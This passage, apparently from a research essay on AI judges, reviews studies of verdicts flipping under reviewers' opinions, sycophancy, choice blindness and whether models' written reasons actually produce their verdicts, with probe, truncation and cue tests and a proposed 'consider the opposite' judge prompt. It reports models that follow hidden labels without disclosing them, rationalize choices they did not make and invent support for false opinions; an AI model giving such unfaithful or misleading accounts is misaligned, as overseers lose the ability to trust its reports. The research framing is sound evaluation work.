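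The correlation can't establish that longer investigation causes flips, because each judge decided for itself how long to investigate. Difficult cases probably take longer, and may also be easier to overturn. A judge may also investigate longer because it has noticed a conflict between the evidence and the opinion. In the database case, the judge had already confirmed the transfer when it began extra checks to reconcile its findings with the expert's view. Pooling the datasets could also create a correlation, because they differed in both flip rates and the amount of work they required. The number of turns also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in Sonnet's flips. To test for a causal effect, an experimenter would have to randomly assign how long judges investigate.

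### Helpful flips and the cost of a guard

The opinion sometimes helped. Across the four judges, 33% of the helpful flips came from better investigation, 38% from a new reading of existing evidence, and 29% from deference to an opinion that happened to be right. In one web research task, the judge had to check whether a director's list of favourite films included a particular title, but the page was blocked. The judge assumed the claim was plausible when it hadn't seen the opinion, but when it had, it found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it, and correctly failed the work.

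Brown and colleagues then tested four defences on Sonnet. The first was a one-line guard that warned the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. Sonnet's rates without a defence differ slightly from those in the main experiment:

| Defence | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line guard | 5% | 12% |
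| Guidance based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to audit verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The guard prevented most of the harmful flips but also more than half of the helpful ones. With Sonnet's starting accuracy of 74.7%, the formula above implies that accuracy is higher with the guard than without it if reviewers are right less than about 68% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, their opinions raise accuracy by 5.5 points without the guard and by only 2.4 with it. The guard may work less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of false information the judge would receive.

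Other experiments have found the same trade-off in models that weren't judging. When Shapira and colleagues had a user or an apparently trustworthy source suggest an answer, Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggested answers were correct, so some of Opus's resistance was a failure to accept good corrections. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them fail more often to give users justified support.

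Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how well 23 open-weight models resist mistaken peers and accept correction from peers who are right. The models answered a question and were then told that several other models all disagreed. On a broad set of exam questions, an instruction to reflect made them keep 7.9 points more of their right answers when the peers were wrong, but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections when the peers were right. Five methods that required an immediate answer all showed nearly the same trade-off, increasing resistance only by reducing openness to correction.

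Working through the question before answering was the only method that raised both resistance and acceptance of corrections, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and factual recall, where they couldn't, it had the same trade-off as the other methods.

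## Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Reasoning through a case before answering can help an AI judge only if its answer depends on that reasoning, and the written reasons don't show by themselves whether it did. Psychologists had earlier faced the same problem when studying people. They solved part of it by controlling the real cause of a choice and then asking people why they had made it.

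### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

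In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

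People also credit influences that had no effect. In one experiment, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased that impact. In an anchoring study, students reported the same moderate reliance on an anchor whether it had strongly affected their estimates or not affected them at all.

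Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they reached it. For example, the weave of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table isn't. People who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as its participants, which supports this explanation. If the theory is right, people's stated reasons will be accurate when the true cause happens to be plausible, even though they didn't observe it at work.

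Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge some weaknesses in these experiments. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A cue can be one of several causes, so a student who credited Tide's fame may have been partly right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual interpretation of the stocking experiment is mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report. The evidence comes from comparing groups, so it can't show that any particular shopper gave a false reason.

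### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

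Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). The total rises to at most 26% when it includes swaps they reported only in an interview afterwards. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but participants still immediately noticed no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces.

Participants' reasons for choices they hadn't made were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for choices they had made. Some participants mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, which can't have influenced their choice. Others mentioned features of the face they had originally picked, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, and those reasons may have been genuine. The experiment therefore shows that detail and confidence are poor signs of whether people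 have invented their reasons, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it in shoppers choosing jam and tea, who detected no more than a third of swaps. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers choose the better of two chatbot responses, a task much closer to judging. They detected only 9% of 200 swaps. One worker chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was then shown the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Workers saw only one response while writing their reasons, so they couldn't compare it with the one they had picked.

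### Three kinds of test for models

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness for models. By its definition, a judge's reasons are faithful only if information flows from the case to the reasons and from the reasons to the verdict. The reasons are *incomplete* if something in the prompt affects the verdict but doesn't appear in them. They are *unnecessary* if changing them would not change the verdict. Unnecessary reasons can still match the verdict every time, because the reasons and the verdict may each come directly from the case.

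Suppose the judge in the chatbot example gives a 2 and writes that the chatbot offered usable instructions. An experimenter could test that reason in three ways:

1. Add a cue, such as a note that the chat came from the newest version of the chatbot. If the score changes and the reasons don't mention the version, they are incomplete.
2. Cut the reasons short, replace them with dots or insert a mistake, then ask for the score. If the score stays the same, it didn't depend on the words that changed.
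3. Train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the score from the model's internal activations before the model has written any reasons. If the probe succeeds, the judge was probably leaning towards that score from the start.

Turpin and colleagues used the first test in 2023, suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), these cues influenced models' answers without any corresponding change in the stated reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models in 2025, the models mentioned relying on them less than 20% of the time. Also in 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found rationalization in ordinary prompts without planted cues. Reasoning models seem substantially more faithful than models that don't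 reason, but the comparison *Lie to Me* (2026) cites for this used only one kind of hint.

A cue test can show that a model left a cue out of its written reasons, but it provides little evidence about the reasons the model does give. A model may follow a hint, fail to mention it, and still check the hinted answer properly. The test also covers only the cues the experimenter planted.

Lanham and colleagues introduced the second kind of test in 2023. They cut short Claude models' reasoning, added mistakes to it, reworded it, and replaced it with meaningless filler. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites their work as evidence that written reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

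Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that a good model can fail this test for a good reason. Suppose a question is so easy that the model can answer it immediately, and an experimenter inserts a mistake into its reasoning. The model can then answer correctly only by ignoring the mistake, which is arguably the better behaviour, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

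Cox and colleagues also found that a model can follow reasoning it doesn't need. They gave five small models yes/no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport. Replacing a model's reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of its answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism questions, where reasoning helped accuracy least, inserting misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

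A judge's first reasons may therefore influence its second verdict even if they played no part in the first.

### Predicting the answer before the reasons

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people might report their mental processes more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them at the right moment. Researchers can interrupt a model this way and also examine its internal state.

Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's answer from its activations just before the first word of reasoning. Given one case that the model would later answer "yes" and one that it would answer "no", the probes distinguished them about 99% of the time on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. On logic questions, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the probes were right between 69% and 88% of the time.

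A probe might succeed even if what it detects doesn't affect the answer. To check, Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed to fit. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence about sport plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning contained only true statements, but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

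This is good evidence that a model can write reasons for an answer that those reasons didn't produce, but weaker evidence that models normally do so. The push continued until the model had written its answer, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the early leaning. Random pushes of the same size also changed many answers, especially in the smaller models, and neither kind of push had much effect on a reasoning model.

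*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, it compared three ways of predicting the final answer: using a probe, stopping the model and making it answer, and asking a different model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On broad knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, well before the text indicated an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods were inaccurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the text became more accurate, with zero meaning they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning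 on the harder science questions may also have come after it had an answer.

Stopping the models once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on the knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. This may help explain why most reflections only confirm an earlier answer. Some reconsideration was genuine, though, since backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the model's leaning, although the two didn't consistently happen at the same point.

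An early leaning doesn't make the later reasoning a rationalization. A judge might suspect after one reading that a chat deserves a 4, then check the transcript and confirm it. The probe would detect the suspicion, but not whether the judge would have changed its mind if the transcript hadn't supported a 4. To find that out, an experimenter has to change what the check finds.

### Labels that judges follow but don't mention

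In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran the cue test on two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each pair appeared with labels stating when or by whom the texts were written, and again with only the labels swapped.

When the first of two factual answers was labelled as dating from 2025 and the second from 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. Swapping the dates lowered this to 42%, a shift of 30 percentage points. The same swap shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. On stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Both judges also favoured work labelled as human over work labelled as AI, by up to 22 points for Gemini on stories, and GPT-4o favoured an "expert" over an unknown author by 18 points.

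None of the judges' reasons mentioned a label, in any condition. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

The paper calls its measure a verdict shift rate, but the reported figures are differences between two selection rates. A shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more changed if some moved in the opposite direction. The smallest shifts, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance.

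The prompt also makes it less surprising that none of the explanations mentioned the bias. The judge had to choose first and then briefly explain "why this response is better", and it wasn't asked what had influenced its choice. A model writes its words in order, so an explanation that comes after a verdict can't have produced it. The result shows that this common kind of explanation can't be relied on to reveal a bias, but it provides little evidence about judges that write their reasons first.

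The follow-up by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used the same type of prompt with six judges and six kinds of label. Most of the judges still rarely or never mentioned the labels, but two of them often did. These are some of the most informative results:

| Judge | Label | Task | Shift in choices (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
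| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |

The judges made both mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson found in people. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned a label that changed most of its verdicts, while Qwen and Gemma often mentioned one that had almost no overall effect. A developer who searched the reasons for signs of bias would miss the bias in Claude 3 Haiku and might wrongly infer one in Qwen and Gemma.

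The last column counts all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect, so even a judge that always disclosed the label's influence wouldn't score 100%. But if swapping the labels changes the verdict in 71 of 100 pairs, the label must have influenced at least one verdict in each of those 71 pairs, and such a judge would mention the label in at least a third of its reasons. All six judges are older models, and none was reviewing an earlier verdict.

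### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu's test of choice blindness in judges is closer to reflection. Fifteen models each chose between two chatbot responses and explained their choice. A follow-up message then falsely stated that the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine of the models almost always objected to the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 had called response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised the same response as focused, clear and relevant. Those later reasons can't have produced the original choice, since they support the response it had rejected.

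Unlike the people in these experiments, the models had a record of their choice in the prompt. In another version, Wu had them first give only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always objected. Keeping a judge's first reasons in the prompt may therefore make it harder for a later message to misrepresent the verdict, a benefit to weigh against the risk of belief perseverance.

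Models that accepted the false statement may have been going along with the user rather than mistaken about their own choice. When the user correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other response, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4%.

### Correcting the labels after the verdict

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges' verdicts and explanations follow irrelevant labels, and whether judges revise when the labels change. Five small open-weight judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

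- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **True:** one label says that a language model wrote the summary, and the other says that a traditional program extracted it from the document.
- **Flipped:** the two labels are the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but contain no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the true labels and judges again.

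In most of the experiments, the same language model paraphrased both summaries, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Because both summaries came from the same model, even the "true" labels were wrong about one of the summaries.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, fixed the evidence in advance:

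1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving any scores or a verdict.
2. The procedure locks the notes, so that the judge can't edit them.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. The total scores determine the verdict.

After the labels were corrected, judges using the first two methods revised 75% to 85% of their verdicts, while those that had fixed their evidence revised 5% to 22%:

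| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria considered first | Evidence fixed first | Ties before the correction, evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% | 88% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% | 90% |

Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons when giving direct verdicts with flipped labels, and again in all 1,000 when the true labels were there from the start. If they had been following the labels, their choices should have reversed. These counts don't fit the explanation that the high revision rates seem to support, which is that the judges followed the false labels and then switched to follow the true ones.

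If the correction had simply led the two judges to the verdict they would have given with the true labels, they would also have had nothing to revise. Yet they revised 76% and 82% of their verdicts. If the counts come from the same comparisons, many of these revisions must have moved away from the verdict that the true labels normally produced. The correction itself may have suggested that the answer should change, as withdrawing a fact seemed to do in the retraction tests. Tapwal and colleagues don't report which way the revisions went, so this is a guess.

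### How much fixing the evidence helped

The drop to 5–22% is large, but ties explain part of it. With fixed evidence, the judges called 82% to 92% of the pairs a tie before the correction. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, and the judges that gave direct verdicts never chose it. But a judge that calls nearly every pair a tie gives few verdicts that a label could overturn. The method would need a similar test on pairs where one summary is clearly better, to check whether it calls those ties too.

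The procedure also makes revision difficult by design, because the scores may use only notes from before the correction and so should hardly change after it. This is useful when the new information is irrelevant, as a label is. It would be harmful if the judge learned something important after writing its notes, such as that the chatbot transcript was missing a message.

Tapwal and colleagues didn't alter the locked notes to see whether the scores would change. The judge wrote the notes before the verdict, but the verdict may not have depended on them. The judge could also see the labels while it wrote the notes, so the labels could have influenced the notes as well as the verdict.

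The study's most direct evidence of rationalization comes from cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels. According to an automatic text comparison, about 43% of Mistral's explanations in these cases used wording that leaned towards the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama's. The share was 10% or less for the other three judges.

A second measure, explanation drift, was between 0.75 and 0.81 for all the judges, which the paper interprets as substantial rewriting. Its formula is

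drift = (1 − similarity)/2

where similarity is 1 for identical texts and can go as low as −1. Rearranged, this gives a similarity between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have a positive similarity, since they discuss the same things. The reported values probably come from a different calculation. If it left out the division by two, the similarity would be about 0.2, which is low but possible. Until someone resolves this, the drift figures aren't good evidence of anything.

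Padding a summary or giving it a more confident tone also swayed the judges, though much less when they fixed their evidence first.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If each revision rate comes from 1,000 comparisons, sampling error would be less than three points, far too little to explain the gap between the methods. It's much less certain that the gap would be as large with other prompts, tasks besides summarization, or the far stronger models that developers now use as judges.

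### What unfaithful reasons are still good for

A reason can leave out what caused a verdict and still be a good reason for it. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to lead to it. Other mathematicians could check the idea without knowing where it came from.

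The same can be true of a judge. Suppose it raises its score for the chatbot from 2 to 3 only because the reflection prompt sounded doubtful, but explains the change by writing that the chatbot repeated its previous message word for word. The explanation omits the real cause, but anyone can confirm the repetition in the transcript, and a developer can try to fix it.

A judge's written reasons are sometimes more accurate than its verdict. When judges in Yin and colleagues' study recognized a fake citation but still called their choice unbiased, a person or program reading the critique could have caught the error.

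A reader who checks the written reasons can also catch both failures that Cox and colleagues produced by altering the model's activations. Without access to the model's internal state, the reader can look up whether Lionel Messi plays basketball and see when a conclusion doesn't follow from the statements before it.

Reasons that are true but selective are much harder to detect. GPT-4o could truthfully praise the first answer's clarity when that answer has the newer date, and the second answer's completeness when the dates are swapped. Both statements would pass a check, even though the date label had decided the verdict. When a verdict depends on weighing several qualities, a list of true observations doesn't show how the judge weighed them. Finding the label's influence requires changing the label and running the judge again.

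Faithful reasons aren't necessarily good ones, either, as when a judge confirms an agent's work and then fails it because an expert disagreed.

How much a judge's reasons matter probably depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A judge can hardly verify 200 customer records without working through them, but it can prefer one of two stories without doing so. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labels shifted choices by an average of 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers. The judges mentioned the labels in only 2% of their explanations for stories and 10% for factual answers. If that pattern holds for other tasks, explanations will reveal least about verdicts on style and overall quality, which are also the hardest to check against a right answer.

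## What considering the opposite does for people and for models

A judge can give reasons that are all true but all favour one side. Making it argue for the other side before it decides, which psychologists call *considering the opposite*, may help. In people, this has reduced biases that remained when they were simply asked to be fair. It can also fail or backfire, and it corrects a mistake people make that language models may not.

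### Asking for fairness and asking for a test

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 Stanford students summaries of two studies on capital punishment, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study on their own side was better. After reading both, the two groups held their original views more strongly.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the experiment with three groups, each with 20 supporters and 20 opponents. The first group got no special instructions. The experimenters told the second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They told the third group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study just as highly, or just as poorly, if it had produced the opposite result.

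The second group became as polarized as the first, while the third became significantly less polarized than either. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) reports that the third group's members no longer rated the studies they agreed with as better.

Stafford explains the difference with two theories of bias. In the first, people are biased because they want to be right, so motivating them to be fair should help. In the second, they already want the truth but don't think of other possibilities, so they need a method. The instruction to be fair gives people a goal, but they still have to work out where they went wrong, and people tend to believe they are less biased than average.

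The instruction to consider the opposite gives people a way to test their own objections. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment dismisses a study because it compared only a few states. Under this instruction, they imagine the same comparison with the murder rates reversed. If they would have accepted that study, their objection was mostly to the result rather than the method. An experimenter who plants different first scores in an AI judge's prompt uses the same logic, changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

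The instruction to be fair made the experimenters' wishes more obvious than the instruction to consider the opposite, but it had less effect. This suggests that guessing what the experimenters wanted does not explain why participants became less polarized. Lord and colleagues found the same difference between the instructions in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also produced the effect, without an explicit instruction.

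Later results with people are mixed:

- In 2009, Barbara O'Brien had students read half of a police file that weakly implicated one man. Those who named a suspect and gave reasons interpreted the rest of the file in a more biased way than students who hadn't named anyone. When students also explained why their suspect might be innocent, they were no more biased than those who had named nobody.
- In 1997, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 98 business students negotiate over a real accident claim. Without help, 35% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 4% when the students first listed weaknesses in their own case. The prompt also warned them about self-serving judgments, so the list may not deserve all the credit.
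- Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 trial lawyers to predict whether they would reach their goals in a real case. Lawyers who first listed reasons they might fail were no more accurate than those who listed them afterwards.
- Daniel Laughlin's 2001 dissertation repeated the test on capital punishment. The effect there was not statistically significant, although it was on opinions about technology in education.

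O'Brien's experiment most closely resembles a judge reviewing its own verdict, because her students had committed to an answer and written reasons for it.

### Arguing against a price

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 German marks and others that he thought it should sell for 5,000. He told half of the experts that a friend had called this price too low (for 2,800) or too high (for 5,000), and asked them for arguments against it. He then asked each expert what the car was worth.

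| Average estimate (marks) | No arguments requested | Arguments against the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| After hearing 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Dividing each gap by the 2,200 marks between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.47 without arguments and 0.16 with them. The arguments reduced the anchoring effect by about two thirds, though each average comes from only 15 people.

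The request had a flaw that matters for AI judges. Only the experts who gave arguments heard that a friend disagreed with the price, so some of the change could have come from the friend's opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that experts who gave more arguments against the high price also gave lower estimates, which suggests that the arguments mattered. But that correlation was only marginally significant (*r* = −0.39), and they found no reliable correlation for the low price.

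In a second experiment, which didn't involve a friend, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing an anchor of 20% or 80% that the experimenters said they had picked at random. One group listed three arguments that each event would happen, another listed three that it wouldn't, and a third listed none.

The arguments moved estimates by about half a standard deviation in the direction argued, whichever anchor the students had seen. They did not reliably change the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors. This suggests that an argument leaves the anchor's effect intact and adds a separate effect, which can cancel the anchor's if the two point in opposite directions.

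Considering the opposite can also overcorrect. When the arguments opposed the anchor, estimates after the high anchor averaged 0.26 standard deviations below the mean and those after the low anchor averaged 0.12 above it, reversing the usual order. Each average comes from only about ten people, so the reversal could be chance, but it illustrates the risk of steering people in a direction chosen in advance. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if a person corrects for an influence that wasn't there.

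They think the method is easier to follow than a warning about anchors. To correct an estimate after a warning, a person has to know which way the anchor moved it and by how much, but to list counterarguments, the person only has to know that the anchor might have had an influence.

### A good alternative and a bad one

The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave 307 students firefighter case histories like those used in belief perseverance studies, but with evidence that favoured neither side. Some students explained why taking risks might make a firefighter successful, and others explained why it might do the reverse. On a 13-point scale where 7 meant no relationship, the first group rated the relationship at 10.12, the second at 5.87, and students who explained nothing at 8.24.

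Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average ratings were between 8.24 and 8.93 in all six combinations, not significantly different from those of students who had explained nothing. Explaining why risk might be irrelevant worked as well as explaining the opposite. These students were also just as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so they hadn't chosen the middle of the scale out of confusion.

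In a third experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division, including the Florida Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to do well. The fans explained how the Montreal Expos might win the division, and some then explained how another team might win.

| Teams whose victory fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Expos | 68.6% |
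| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64.5% |

Writing about a plausible second team removed most or all of the bias, but writing about the Marlins, an implausible one, made no significant difference. Fans who wrote about a plausible rival also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although most of them hadn't written about that team. Hirt and Markman conclude that one believable alternative leads people to think of others, while an unbelievable one may reassure them that their first answer was right.

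These results seem to conflict with the study of political events, in which extra arguments for one side moved estimates further that way. In another experiment by Hirt and Markman, about a game between two teams, students' predictions returned to normal even when they explained two wins by the same team, by different margins. The tasks may account for the difference, because explaining a different result requires setting the first explanation aside, while adding arguments leaves it in place. If so, a judge that gave a score of 2 should explain why a 4 might be right rather than list faults in the 2.

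Asking people for many counterarguments can work worse than asking for a few. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was easy to foresee. They asked people for either two or ten ways an event might have turned out otherwise. People found it hard to list ten, and doing so increased their hindsight bias. Presumably they took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many.

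### Averaging two opposed estimates

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) propose that people who have argued against their first estimate keep it and average it with a second one, a method they call *dialectical bootstrapping*. According to MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009), the person considers which assumptions behind the first estimate could be wrong, then makes the second from somewhat different knowledge.

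In their experiment, 101 students at the University of Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events twice. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the average of the two estimates was 4.1% more accurate than the first for students who used the method, and 72% of them benefited. The gain was 0.3% for students who just made two best guesses.

Suppose an event happened in 1850. Someone first guesses 1800 and then, after questioning their assumptions, 1880. The average, 1840, is closer than either guess because one guess is too early and the other too late. If the second guess had been 1820, the average would have been 1810, which is better than the first guess but worse than the second.

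In general, if the two estimates have typical errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2*r s*₁*s*₂)/4

When the estimates are equally accurate, this is *s*²(1 + *r*)/2. Averaging halves the squared error if the errors are unrelated, reduces it by only 10% if *r* is 0.8, and does nothing if the second estimate repeats the first one's errors. Averaging can help even when the second estimate is worse than the first. If the errors are unrelated, it helps as long as the second estimate's typical error is less than 1.73 times the first's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.30.

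Like considering the opposite, waiting between two guesses can make their errors more independent. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) cite a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler in which a delay had this effect, presumably because people forgot some of what had led to their first guess. Deleting the first answer from a model's prompt is a more complete form of forgetting.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list seven studies besides their own, the earliest from 1932, that support the benefit of averaging one person's estimates. Whether deliberately considering the opposite adds to that benefit is more controversial. *Quantifying accuracy improvement in sets of pooled judgments* (2013) questions both the method and how to measure its gains.

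### A judge that has to argue for the other answer

The chatbot conversation can be turned into a comparison of two replies. The customer has just written "Continue where we left off". Reply A repeats the previous message about how to contact the shopper. Reply B asks whether the customer has managed to reach the shopper and offers to fetch a specialist if not. The judge prefers A because it gives complete instructions, and scores A at 4 and B at 3 out of 5. (The replies and scores are invented.) The second prompt could then ask the judge to:

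1. Write the strongest case that B is the better reply, quoting the conversation for each point.
2. Check each point against the conversation and drop any that it doesn't support.
3. Score A and B separately with the original rubric.
4. Name the reply with the higher score.

For this pair, the judge might write that A repeats a message the customer has already received, while B checks whether the problem is solved. Both points are easy to confirm. If the judge now scores A at 3 and B at 5, it has changed its verdict for a reason it had missed.

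A developer could follow the prompt used by Lord and colleagues more closely by asking the judge whether it would have excused the repetition if B had contained it. This tests whether the judge applied the same standard to both replies, without asking for new arguments. Swapping which reply contains the repeated message and running the judge again is more reliable than asking it to imagine the swap.

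The developer can also average the two rounds of scores. A's scores of 4 and 3 average 3.5 and B's scores of 3 and 5 average 4, so B still wins. Averaging makes a difference when the second round is close. If the second-round scores had been 3 for A and 3.5 for B, B would have won on that round alone, but A would have won on the averages, 3.5 to 3.25. Averaging keeps a weak counterargument from overturning a clear first verdict, but it also keeps some first-round errors that the second round would have fixed.

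### How the prompt could fail

The judge might write a token counterargument. "B is shorter" satisfies the instruction without challenging the verdict, and rejecting it could make the first verdict look well tested. This is the Marlins problem, and it's worse when a judge is defending its verdict, because the judge picks the counterargument it has to answer. Requiring quotations helps a little. Having a separate call write the case for B without seeing the verdict would help more, although that is no longer purely self-reflection.

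Demanding a strong case for B can cause the opposite failure. When B is plainly worse, no strong case exists, and a model that has to produce one may exaggerate or make something up. Judges in the experiments by Brown and colleagues sometimes invented support for a false expert opinion. The prompt should therefore let the judge answer that it found no good case for B.

The request may also imply criticism. A judge that prefers A and is then asked only about B's strengths could infer that somebody disagrees with it, as the car experts could from the friend's remark. Telling the judge that a coin toss decided which reply it must defend would remove most of that implication, much as announcing that the anchors were random did in the study of political events. The pipeline would have to actually toss the coin, so the judge would defend the reply it already preferred half of the time.

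Even without implied criticism, the prompt could lead a judge to overturn correct verdicts. If a judge picks the better of two replies 80% of the time, then arguing for the other reply means arguing for the worse one in 80% of comparisons. At that accuracy, the second pass helps only if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is more than four times the share of correct verdicts it overturns.

### A fair test of the prompt

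A test should report both rates for the same cases under at least four conditions:

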